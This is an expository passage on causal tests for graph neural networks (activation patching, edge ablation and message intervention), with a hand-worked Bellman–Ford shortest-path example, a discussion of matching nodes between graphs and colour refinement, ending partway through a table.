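# Activation patching, edge ablation and message intervention as causal tests in graph neural networks

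## Message passing and the places where one can intervene

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a road map as a graph with junctions as nodes and roads as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and keeps a vector of numbers for each node. Each layer updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. After the last layer, the GNN makes a prediction for each node, such as a junction's distance from a depot, or a single prediction for the whole graph, such as a molecule's energy.

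To find out how a graph neural network arrives at its predictions, researchers change part of its computation and observe the effect on the output. They replace a node's vector with one from another input (activation patching), remove an edge (edge ablation), or set the message one node sends another to a chosen value (message intervention). These tests are causal because they show what the output depends on, whereas a correlation between an internal value and the output may only mean that both have a common cause. Most of the method comes from work on language models, whose input is an ordered sequence of words. The nodes of a graph have no order, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the method to graphs.

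### One layer of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were variants of one scheme, which they named message passing. In each layer every node sends a message to each neighbour, combines the messages that reach it, and updates its own vector:

$$h_v^{(l)} = U^{(l)}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} m_{uv}^{(l)}\Big), \qquad m_{uv}^{(l)} = M^{(l)}\big(h_u^{(l-1)},\, h_v^{(l-1)},\, e_{uv}\big)$$

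The vector $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$ after layer $l$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's input features, such as an atom's element. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours that send messages to $v$. The vector $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ in layer $l$. A learned function $M$ computes it from the sender's state, the receiver's state and the edge features $e_{uv}$, such as a bond type or a road length. Some networks omit the receiver's state. The operator $\bigoplus$ aggregates the messages by sum, mean, minimum, maximum or any other operation that ignores the order of its inputs. A second learned function, $U$, computes the new state from the old state and the aggregated messages. An undirected edge counts as two arcs, one in each direction, so it carries two messages per layer. If the task requires one answer per graph, a readout function combines all the final node states.

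Gilmer and colleagues use $m$ for the sum of the messages arriving at a node. The separate terms matter more for interventions, because an experimenter can alter one and leave the others unchanged.

Three common architectures weight their messages differently. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, sums the neighbours' states with equal weight and adds the node's own state multiplied by $1+\epsilon$. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) multiplies the message from $u$ to $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where the degree, $\deg$, is a node's number of neighbours. *Graph Attention Networks* (2017) has the network learn a score for each neighbour and convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using a softmax function.

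Intervening on one neighbour or edge can change the weights on others. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives the softmax denominator as a sum over all neighbours of the receiving node, so changing one neighbour shifts the weight on every other. In a GCN, removing an edge changes the degrees of both its endpoints and therefore the weights on their remaining edges, which is one reason "removing an edge" can mean more than one thing.

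The choice of aggregation also affects what an intervention can reveal. Xu and colleagues show that a sum can preserve the full collection of incoming vectors, including repeats, while a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum preserves only which values occur. Under a maximum, altering a message that lies below the current largest one may have no effect. This null result establishes only that the message did not determine the maximum on this input, and it might do so on another.

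The functions $M$ and $U$ are the same for every node, and $\bigoplus$ ignores the order of its inputs. A GNN is therefore permutation equivariant, which means that relabelling the nodes relabels the outputs and changes nothing else. A graph-level output does not change if the readout also ignores order, as Gilmer and colleagues require. Because node numbers are arbitrary, "node 5" in one graph has no natural counterpart in another, so an experimenter must decide which nodes correspond before moving a state between graphs.

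### Activation patching in language models

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a network, the base run, with the value from another, the donor run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the value at one chosen place with the stored one. The model computes everything downstream from the new value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the chosen place carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

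The two prompts are otherwise alike. Both are in English and ask for a location, so the patch cannot reveal the parts of the model that handle language or the type of question. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this the main advantage over plain ablation, which replaces a value with zero or its dataset average and so disrupts every function the value serves. They add that zero has no special meaning in the network. Choosing the replacement value, or baseline, is also a problem when intervening on graphs.

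The size of the effect needs a scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it by the gap between the two unpatched runs. With $y$ for the measured output,

$$\text{effect} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{base}}}{y_{\text{donor}} - y_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the output, and 1 means that it made the output equal the donor's. For language models, the recommended $y$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. For a GNN that predicts a distance, $y$ can be the predicted distance.

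They also found that the results depend heavily on how one makes the second input. When they located factual recall in the language model GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another landmark. They suspect that the noise puts the model in a state unlike any that arose during training.

Experimenters have patched whole layers, attention heads (the units in a language model that move information between words) and single neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats all of these as special cases of patching a subspace, a set of directions in the vector. Each measurement requires another run of the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the technique to models that control robots, names the compute needed for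 a fine-grained sweep over a large model as its chief drawback.

#### Restoring and breaking

Suppose the network shows some behaviour on a clean input but not on a corrupted one. An experimenter can patch clean values into the corrupted run and see which of them restore the behaviour. This tests whether the patched part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The experimenter can also patch corrupted values into the clean run and see which of them break the behaviour, which tests whether the part is necessary.

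Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. In a toy circuit that shows why, parts A and B feed part C, which gives the output. A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run.

| How C combines A and B | Restore A alone | Break A alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | output stays at 0 | output falls to 0 | +1 |
| C = A or B | output rises to 1 | output stays at 1 | −1 |

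In the first circuit only breaking A shows that it matters, and in the second only restoring it does. The last column gives the interaction, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines as the clean output, minus the output with A alone restored, minus the output with A alone broken, plus the corrupted output. The paper proves that the effect of breaking a part equals the effect of restoring it plus this interaction. The "and" circuit gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the "or" circuit gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

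The gap can be wide in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures. The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, but 0.10 on a year-completion task in GPT-2 XL. The interaction disappears when everything downstream of the patch is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

The downstream computation in a GNN is seldom affine. With sum aggregation, messages interact only when the update function applies a nonlinearity to their total. With minimum or maximum aggregation, they interact in the aggregation itself. If two neighbours tie for the extreme value, removing either message alone leaves the result unchanged, as in the "or" circuit.

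A sufficiency test can mislead when it patches a late component. Such a component already depends on everything before it, so patching it may restore the behaviour even though the important computation happened earlier. In the extreme case for a GNN, if the prediction at $v$ depends only on its final state $h_v^{(L)}$, patching that state always yields the donor's prediction, and the experimenter learns nothing from the result.

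#### Where the technique came from

The founding papers no longer represent current practice. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) connects several of them. In 2020 Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, a framework from causal inference for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the same year Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied what they called interchange interventions to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study where a model recalls facts. Wang and colleagues then worked out how GPT-2 small completes "John gave a book to" with "Mary" when an earlier clause has named both people.

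Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or features of the model and the edges are the flow of information between them. Some of the 26 heads were backups that show a strong effect only after the heads they duplicate are disabled, so patching heads one at a time tends to miss them.

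Papers define "activation patching" differently. Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms for fixing some variables to the values they would have had under a different input. Other papers use the term more loosely. *MINAR* (2026), by He, Jenne and colleagues, which brought automated circuit discovery to GNNs, uses it to mean removing a connection between two neurons, and its definition does not involve values from another run.

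### Four places to intervene in a GNN

An experimenter can set a node state $h_u^{(l)}$ or a message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ at one layer, add or remove an edge of the input graph, or change a weight that all nodes share.

Replacing the state of node $u$ changes $u$'s own update and every message it sends in the next layer, whereas replacing one message changes only its receiver. Message replacement is therefore more selective, and it most closely resembles path patching in language models, in which a patch affects only one chosen downstream component. If the message function also depends on the receiver's state, as in one variant that Gilmer and colleagues tried, a message from the donor run carries information about both the sender and the receiver in that run.

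Cutting an edge is less targeted than blocking a message because it removes both arcs in every layer and changes anything else the network computes from the set of edges. Changing a weight is even less targeted because it acts at every node at once, and in every layer if the layers share weights, as they did in the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues.

He et al. distinguish two pictures of a graph neural network. In the unrolled picture, every neuron appears once for each node of the input graph, because the network applies it at each node. In the shared picture, each neuron appears only once and the input graph is left out. Their shortest-path model has 18,240 connections between neurons in the shared picture. Unrolled on one of their 200-node test graphs, it would have more than 3.6 million even if each connection were copied only once per node, and the full count would be higher because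 the network evaluates its message function once per arc.

States and messages belong to the unrolled picture, and patching them tests which nodes and arcs mattered in a particular graph. Interventions on weights, which belong to the shared picture, test what the network does on every graph. He and colleagues wanted a circuit that holds across graphs, so they kept one copy of each neuron and averaged its scores over the nodes. They use "computation graph" to mean the graph of neurons, whereas some authors in the GNN literature use it for the layered pattern of messages between nodes.

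### How far an intervention reaches

In most language models a patch can affect everything downstream of it. In a message-passing network the graph sets a limit, and the limit follows from the layer equation. Take a network of $L$ layers and change the state of node $u$ after layer $l$. In layer $l+1$, a node's new state depends only on its own old state and on those of its neighbours, so the change can show up at $u$ and at the nodes one step from $u$, and nowhere else. The next layer carries it at most one step further. After the remaining $L-l$ layers it has travelled at most $L-l$ steps:

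$$\text{changing } h_u^{(l)} \text{ can alter the output at } v \text{ only if } d(u,v) \le L-l$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the number of arcs on the shortest route from $u$ to $v$. In a three-layer network, a patch after layer 1 reaches nodes up to two steps away. A patch after layer 3 reaches only the patched node.

A changed message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ first changes $h_v^{(l)}$, so its effect reaches nodes within $L-l$ steps of the receiver. Deleting an edge in a GIN first changes the edge's two endpoints in layer 1, so the effect reaches nodes within $L-1$ steps of either endpoint. In a GCN the effect reaches $L$ steps, because the deletion also changes the endpoints' degrees, which alters what they send to their other neighbours in layer 1. A changed weight has no such limit because it acts at every node.

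After $l$ layers, a node's state reflects the graph up to $l$ steps around it, as Xu and colleagues point out. A later patch therefore brings in information about a larger part of the donor graph than an earlier one, but can spread it less widely in the base graph.

An intervention's reach is where it can have an effect. The effect may still be zero within that reach, for instance when max aggregation discards the altered message. The effect must be zero beyond it, whatever the network has learned, so a null result there is no evidence about the network. If an effect does appear there, either the code has an error or the experimenter has overlooked a channel.

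Such channels are common. A readout that pools all nodes, for example by summing their final states, connects every node directly to the graph-level output, so distance to the output no longer matters. A virtual node provides a similar shortcut within the layers. Gilmer and colleagues tried a "master" node joined to every other node, which puts any two nodes at most two steps apart. The rule still holds on this enlarged graph, but with two layers left it no longer excludes anything. All-to-all attention, in which every node receives messages from every other node in each layer, reduces the distance to one.

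These shortcuts can make a network more accurate. When Gilmer and colleagues withheld the positions of the atoms, their basic network's average error was 3.47 times the level chemists aim for. Virtual edges between unbonded atoms reduced this to 2.90 times, and the master node reduced it to 2.62.

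## A shortest-path calculation worked by hand

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from one node of a graph, the source, to every other node. At each step, every node compares its current distance with the distances available through its neighbours. This step has the same form as a message-passing layer, so all the interventions described above apply to it, and anyone can check the results on a small graph by hand. Because the rule is fully known, we can also see when a test gives a misleading answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends starting with toy models of this kind that have redundant causes built in before turning to large networks.

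Write $d_v^{(k)}$ for the distance that node $v$ holds after step $k$, and $w_{uv}$ for the weight, or length, of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The update is

$$d_v^{(k)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(k-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Each node's state is a single number, the message from $u$ to $v$ is $d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}$, and the aggregation is a minimum. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) points out that a GNN with minimum aggregation and one layer per step can perform this calculation exactly. Networks can also learn the rule from examples, but this section requires no training.

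The first term in the formula is the node's own previous value, so a distance cannot increase from one step to the next. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also writes this term out. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets the same result by treating each node as its own neighbour, at distance zero.

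The source starts at 0. Every other node starts at a large number that stands for "no route found yet". Nerem and colleagues require this number to exceed the sum of all the edge weights, so that it is larger than the length of any shortest route.

The example graph has a source s, a target t and two nodes between them, a and b. Its five edges are s–a with weight 2, s–b with weight 5, a–b with weight 1, a–t with weight 6 and b–t with weight 1. The weights add up to 15, so a starting value of 16 would be large enough. The example uses 1000, as He and colleagues did for their trained network.

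| | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1000 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In step 1, a receives 0 + 2 = 2 from the source and b receives 0 + 5 = 5. Neither a nor b had a route at the start of the step, so t receives 1000 + 6 = 1006 from a and 1000 + 1 = 1001 from b, and keeps its own 1000. In step 2, t receives 2 + 6 = 8 from a and 5 + 1 = 6 from b, and keeps the smaller value, 6.

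The true distance from s to t is 4, along s–a–b–t. After $h$ steps, each node holds the length of the shortest route from s with at most $h$ edges (Friedrichs and Lenzen, 2015, *Parallel Metric Tree Embedding based on an Algebraic View on Moore-Bellman-Ford*), so finding this three-edge route takes three steps. The interventions below use the two-step calculation unless stated otherwise, so t = 6 before any intervention.

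### Replacing a node's state

Take the run above as the base run. For a donor, use the same graph with the weight of s–b reduced from 5 to 1. After step 1 the donor has b = 1. Copy that value into the base run in place of b = 5 and carry out step 2 with the base run's own weights:

$$t = \min(1000,\ 2+6,\ 1+1) = 2$$

The donor's output is also 2, so the normalised effect is (2 − 6)/(2 − 6) = 1. Patching this one state transfers the whole difference in output between the two runs.

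With a donor in which s–a has weight 1 instead of 2, copying the donor's value a = 1 into the base run reduces the message from a to t from 8 to 7. This is still more than the 6 from b, so t stays at 6. The normalised effect is undefined because the donor's output is also 6, which makes the denominator zero. An experimenter who looks only at normalised effects would have to discard this pair of runs, even though the raw output shows that the patch left t unchanged.

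No other donor would have given a different result. The message from a to t is a's distance plus 6, and a's distance cannot be negative when the weights are non-negative, so the message is always at least 6, the value t already receives from b.

The patch still lowers b from 3 to 2 in step 2, because b can now be reached through a at a distance of 1 + 1. A third step would carry this change to t, which would end at 3 instead of 4. Patching the state of a after step 1 therefore lowers the three-step answer by 1 but does not affect the two-step answer.

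### Cutting messages

To cut a message is to let the receiver compute its minimum without it. Cutting the two messages that reach t in step 2, separately and together, gives these results:

| Cut in step 2 | t |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| a→t | 6 |
| b→t | 8 |
| Both | 1000 |

Cutting a→t alone does not change t's value, because the better route through b is still in place. Cutting b→t alone changes it by 2, the gap between the best message and the second best, because t falls back on the route through a. Cutting both edges changes it by 994. Each single cut leaves the other route intact, so neither shows how much t depends on having at least one of the two routes.

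Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this, which Mueller applies to neural networks. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, a situation called preemption. Removing one cause at a time may reveal Suzy's throw, but it will reveal Billy's only if Suzy's has already been removed. The message a→t corresponds to Billy's throw. When b→t has already been cut, cutting a→t raises t from 8 to 1000.

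If both rocks strike at the same moment, the breakage is overdetermined, and removing either throw alone changes nothing. Lowering the weight of a–t from 6 to 4 produces this case. Both messages are then 6, each single cut leaves t at 6, and cutting both still gives 1000. Overdetermination is harder to detect than preemption because cutting messages one at a time reveals no effect to follow up. The experimenter has to cut messages in sets, and a node with 20 neighbours has more than a million such sets. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reject exhaustive testing of combinations for this reason.

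The choice of output measure also matters. If the output is only whether t has been reached, meaning that its value is below 1000, the original graph is overdetermined too, because t remains reachable after either single cut. Measuring the distance reveals the role of b→t, which this yes-or-no measure hides.

Masking is probably less severe in language models. Mueller notes that when several components of a network cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each one is measurable. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of an ablated component's contribution. In the example, b→t lowers t by 994 when it is the only message, and the backup makes up for 992 of that, or 99.8%. Because a minimum does not add its inputs, a backup that is nearly as good as the original hides the original's effect almost completely.

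#### Restoring messages one at a time

Restoring messages instead of cutting them reveals both routes. With both messages cut, t = 1000. Restoring only a→t gives 8, and restoring only b→t gives 6. The two messages behave like the "or" circuit described earlier, in which only restoring a part reveals its role. An "and" circuit needs the opposite test, so Chen and colleagues combine the two.

On the normalised scale, restoring a→t achieves (8 − 1000)/(6 − 1000), or 99.8% of the full effect. This figure depends heavily on the arbitrary starting value of 1000. With a starting value of 16, it would be (8 − 16)/(6 − 16), or 80%.

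Masking can also make the result of an automated search depend on the order in which it tests messages. Suppose a greedy search discards any message if removing it changes t by less than 3. If the search tests a→t first, it discards that message, must then keep b→t, and returns b→t as the circuit. If it tests b→t first, it discards that message because t changes by only 2, and returns a→t. Both circuits reproduce the output to within the tolerance, but each leaves out a route. A check that Chen and colleagues adopt from earlier work detects this by removing the returned circuit from the full model and testing whether the behaviour fails. Here it does not fail, because removing b→t leaves t at 8 and removing a→t leaves it at 6, both within the tolerance.

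#### The step at which the cut is made

The edge s–b carries a message from s to b in every step, and the value at t depends on which message the experimenter cuts. If the experimenter cuts the step 1 message, b still has 1000 after step 1. It then sends 1001 to t in step 2, so t takes the 8 from a. If the experimenter cuts only the step 2 message, b already has its 5 from step 1 and still sends 6 to t, so t = 6.

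The second result was certain in advance because, by the rule on how far an intervention reaches, a message that arrives at b in the last step can change only b's final state. The null result for a→t was not certain, since that message does reach t and would have set its value if the weights had been different.

Deleting s–b from the graph removes the message in both steps and gives t = 8, the same as the step 1 cut. With three steps, however, t ends at 4 with or without the edge, because by then b has a distance of 3 through a, which is shorter than the direct distance of 5.

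### What to put in place of a message

Code that runs a GNN often cannot leave a message out, so an experimenter overwrites it with a baseline value, commonly zero. Zero fails badly in this calculation because a message of 0 means that t is at distance 0 from the source, which makes it the strongest message t could receive. Setting b→t to 0 gives t = min(1000, 8, 0) = 0, and setting a→t to 0 gives t = min(1000, 0, 6) = 0. The test makes the two messages look equally important, and removing either one appears to bring t closer to the source.

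The value that stands for a missing message depends on the aggregation. *Learnable Commutative Monoids for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes an aggregation as an operation that ignores order and grouping and has an identity element, a value that changes nothing when combined with any other. The identity is 0 for a sum. It is infinity for a minimum, or in practice any number too large to affect the result. The paper gives 0 for a maximum, which is correct only if messages are never negative; otherwise the identity is minus infinity. An average has no fixed identity, because an extra message also changes the count.

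Graph algorithms already rely on this. GraphBLAS is a standard for expressing them as matrix operations, where each matrix entry holds the edge weight for a pair of nodes. *Mathematical Foundations of the GraphBLAS* (Kepner, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the entry for "no edge" must be neutral for whichever operation combines the values, and that for shortest paths it is infinity. Adding an edge weight must also leave the entry unchanged, and infinity plus any weight is still infinity. The stand-in 1000 fails this second requirement, since 1000 + 1 = 1001. The error is harmless here only because t keeps its own 1000 as a candidate.

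Zero is neutral too, but for the addition of weights. Friedrichs and Lenzen make the distinction explicit: travelling a distance of 0 leaves information unchanged, travelling an infinite distance loses it, and the neutral element of the aggregation encodes "no available information". An experimenter who sets "the edge" to zero may thus be doing one of several things, each with its own result:

| Change in step 2 | Applied to b→t | Applied to a→t |
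|---|---|---|
| Message removed, or set to 1000 | 8 | 6 |
| Message set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's state set to 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Edge weight set to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Message set to the average, 7 | 7 | 6 |

The last row uses 7, the average of the two messages that reach t (8 and 6). It ranks the messages correctly by importance but halves the effect of b→t, from 2 to 1. This graph could never have produced a 7, because no route of one or two edges from s to t has that length, although Heimersheim and Nanda regard averages as slightly more principled than zeros. Mueller gives a similar example from Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle but their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

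If the average also includes one message from a node that had no route yet, say 1001, it rises to 338. Replacing b→t with 338 gives t = 8, the same result as removing the message. Replacing a message with the average can therefore act as a false route or as a true removal, depending on how many unreached nodes the data contain.

### Holding a message fixed

The remaining intervention tests whether an input affects the output through one particular message. The experimenter changes the input but clamps the message, holding it at the value it had before the change. If the output still changes, the input must affect it through something other than that message.

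Reducing the weight of s–b from 5 to 1 gives b = 1 after step 1, a message of 2 from b to t, and t = 2. If the message b→t is clamped at its original 6, the same change in weight gives t = min(1000, 8, 6) = 6, so it no longer affects t. The converse test leaves the weight at 5 and sets only the message to 2, its value after the change. This also gives t = 2. The whole effect of the change in weight on t, a drop of 4, therefore passes through this one message.

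Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the general definitions. The natural direct effect is the effect that remains when the intermediate variable is held at its original value. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the intermediate variable, to the value it would have taken if the cause had changed. Pearl illustrates the direct effect with a discrimination case, in which a court asks whether an employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of the other sex with the same qualifications.

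In a linear model, the first test is enough. The indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct one, so an effect that vanishes under clamping must have gone through the clamped message. This reasoning fails for a minimum, which is not linear. Suppose the source starts at 3 instead of 0. The message from a to t rises from 8 to 11, the message from b rises from 6 to 9, and t rises from 6 to 9. With b→t clamped at 6, t stays at 6, which suggests that the entire effect of 3 goes through b→t. But raising b→t alone to 9 takes t only to 8, because the message from a is still 8. The last unit of the effect appears only when both messages change. This is masking again, and running the test in both directions reveals it.

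The direct effect can also depend on the value at which one holds the message. Reducing the weight of s–a from 2 to 1 lowers a→t from 8 to 7. With b→t clamped at its original 6, t stays at 6 and the direct effect is zero. With b→t clamped at 1000, the same change lowers t from 8 to 7. Pearl calls the second quantity a controlled direct effect, because the experimenter chooses the value. The two quantities also differ for a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, if the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin is held at the untreated level of none, but it works if aspirin is held at a normal dose.

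## Matching nodes between graphs that have no fixed order

In the shortest-path example, the base and donor runs used the same four nodes, so it was obvious which donor value belonged at b. The match is less obvious when the donor is a different graph, or even the same graph with its nodes stored in a different order.

### Position in text, index in a graph

Experimenters usually patch language models by position, which means they have to align even similar prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Counted in words, "in" is fifth in the first prompt and fourth in the second, so its positions match only when counted from the end.

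In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of alignment. Under full alignment, all prompts come from one template, with the same number of tokens (the words or pieces of words a model reads) and the same meaning at each position. Under partial alignment, only certain roles recur. For the name-completion task described earlier, Wang and colleagues identified five such roles by hand, including the first and second mention of the repeated name.

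Tokens in two prompts can be matched by position because word order is part of the input and the experimenter can write both prompts with the same structure. Graphs generally have no canonical node order, as *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) notes, so a node's index is only a storage location.

The four-node graph shows how much can depend on the index. After step 1, the donor in which s–b has weight 1 holds s = 0, a = 2, b = 1 and t = 1000. Suppose the code overwrites the third node of the base run, b, with the third node of the donor run. If the donor file lists the nodes as s, a, b, t, then b receives 1 and t ends at 2, as before. If the file lists them as s, b, a, t, then b receives a's value, 2, and t ends at 3. Neither graph has changed, but the normalised effect has fallen from 1 to 0.75. Any of the four donor nodes could be stored third:

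| Donor node copied into b | Value | t after step 2 | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| a | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| t | 1000 | 8 | −0.5 |

At a given layer, a state patch therefore consists of a base graph $G$, a donor graph $G'$ and a node matching $\mu$, which assigns a donor node $\mu(v)$ to each base node $v$ that the experimenter patches:

$$h_v^{(l)}(G) \leftarrow h_{\mu(v)}^{(l)}(G')$$

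Geiger and colleagues define an interchange intervention on a single causal model, where every input sets the same variables, so no matching is needed. An unrolled GNN has different variables for each graph, and the experimenter has to specify which of them correspond.

Now renumber the base graph by a permutation $\pi$ and the donor graph by a permutation $\sigma$. Node $v$ becomes $\pi(v)$ and its counterpart becomes $\sigma(\mu(v))$. By equivariance both keep their states. The same vector therefore goes to the same place if the new matching sends $\pi(v)$ to $\sigma(\mu(v))$, which means replacing $\mu$ by

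$$\mu^{*} = \sigma \circ \mu \circ \pi^{-1}$$

With this replacement, renumbering the graphs only renumbers the outputs. The "same index" rule does not update the matching for the permutations $\pi$ and $\sigma$, so it gives the same patch after renumbering only if both move each pair of matched nodes to the same new number. This holds when the donor is a copy of the base graph with different features and the code never reorders either one.

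### Nodes that have identical states

A symmetry of a graph, or automorphism, is a renumbering $\varphi$ that leaves the graph unchanged, including its node features and edge weights. By equivariance, $\varphi(v)$ has the same state in the renumbered graph as $v$ had in the original. Since the two graphs are the same, $h_{\varphi(v)}^{(l)} = h_v^{(l)}$ in every layer. Nodes that symmetries map onto one another form an orbit, and *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) likewise states that a GNN represents all nodes of an orbit identically. *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations* (2019) gives the example of a food web in which the lynx and the orca share an orbit.

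Swapping the states of two such nodes replaces each vector with an equal one. The output cannot change, whatever the network has learned.

This freedom does not extend to several nodes chosen one at a time. *Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction with Subgraph Sketching* (2022) points out that pairs of symmetric nodes need not themselves be symmetric. In a ring of six identical nodes, some symmetry takes any node to any other, but none takes two neighbours to two opposite nodes. Patching donor states into two neighbours can therefore have a different effect from patching the same states into two opposite nodes. *Autobahn* (2021), which builds networks by matching parts of a graph to templates, fixes the match to such a ring only up to a rotation. Any rotation works for a patching experiment, provided that it is the same for every node.

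#### Colour refinement

Two nodes can also have identical states without being symmetric. An old procedure for comparing graphs, colour refinement (also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test), finds these cases. Every node starts with a colour that represents its input features. In each round, two nodes keep the same colour only if their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. The procedure stops when a round separates no more nodes.

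This example shows it on a path of five nodes with identical features. The lower rows show a simple network in which every node starts at 1 and adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour at the start | A | A | A | A | A |
| Colour after round 1 | B | C | C | C | B |
| Colour after round 2 | D | E | F | E | D |
| State at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
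| State after layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| State after layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A message-passing layer uses the same information as a round of colour refinement: a node's own state and the collection of its neighbours' states. Two nodes with the same colour after $l$ rounds therefore have the same state after $l$ layers. If the edges have features, the colours must take them into account. Similarly, Xu and colleagues prove that a GNN can give two graphs different representations only if colour refinement also tells them apart.

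Copying the state of p2 into p3 thus has no effect after layer 1, so it is only a useful test after layer 2, where it replaces 9 with 8. The surroundings of the two nodes look the same up to one step away, although the nodes are not symmetric. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (2026) uses in a proof the fact that a message-passing network gives two nodes the same value if the graphs within $k$ steps of each node have the same form.

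Some pairs of nodes never get different colours. In a graph made of a triangle and a separate ring of six nodes, all with the same features, every node has two neighbours, so all nine keep the same colour however many rounds follow. Swapping activations between the triangle and the ring therefore can't have any effect. Ring size might matter a great deal to a chemist, but this null result would come from the architecture, and training could not change it.

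A particular network may fail to distinguish some nodes that colour refinement does. For example, if the network on the path averaged the numbers instead of adding them, all five nodes would stay at 1 in every layer.

Extra input features can distinguish nodes that the edges alone would leave symmetric. For example, some of the algorithm tasks that He and colleagues studied give every node a position between 0 and 1. Other networks receive eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, the table of which nodes are joined, as information about where each node lies in the graph. Eigenvectors may not separate symmetric nodes, however. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, and so is the choice of basis when several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue. *Expressive Sign Equivariant Networks for Spectral Geometric Learning* (2023) proves that symmetric nodes still receive identical representations if the network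 ignores these arbitrary choices.

The easiest precaution is to compare the two vectors before patching and discard the pair if they are equal up to rounding error. Nodes with the same colour have the same state even when one is in the base graph and the other is in the donor graph, so a perfect structural match is useless for patching. A useful match pairs nodes that correspond in one respect, such as their role in the task, and differ in another, such as their distance from the source.

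### Exchanging messages and exchanging states

Suppose nodes $u$ and $w$ both send messages to $v$, and an experimenter swaps $m_{uv}$ and $m_{wv}$ just before aggregation. Node $v$ still receives the same collection of vectors, and aggregation ignores order, so $h_v$ cannot change. Nothing else in the network uses these two messages, so the rest of the run also stays the same.

This provides a check on the code. If the output does change, either the code has replaced the wrong vectors or the network does not aggregate as described. A tiny difference is acceptable, because adding the same terms in a different order can change how the sum is rounded. The output would also stay the same if the code never applied the intervention, so the check needs a second test that should change the output, such as adding a large number to one of the messages.

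Every weight must be applied to the messages before they are swapped. If a graph attention network gives two messages, 10 and 20, the weights 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Swapping the unweighted messages changes the total to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19, while swapping the weighted ones, 9 and 2, leaves it at 11.

Exchanging the states of $u$ and $w$ is a different test, because a state affects more than the one receiver. Give the five nodes of the path the states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and apply the adding network for one layer:

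| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
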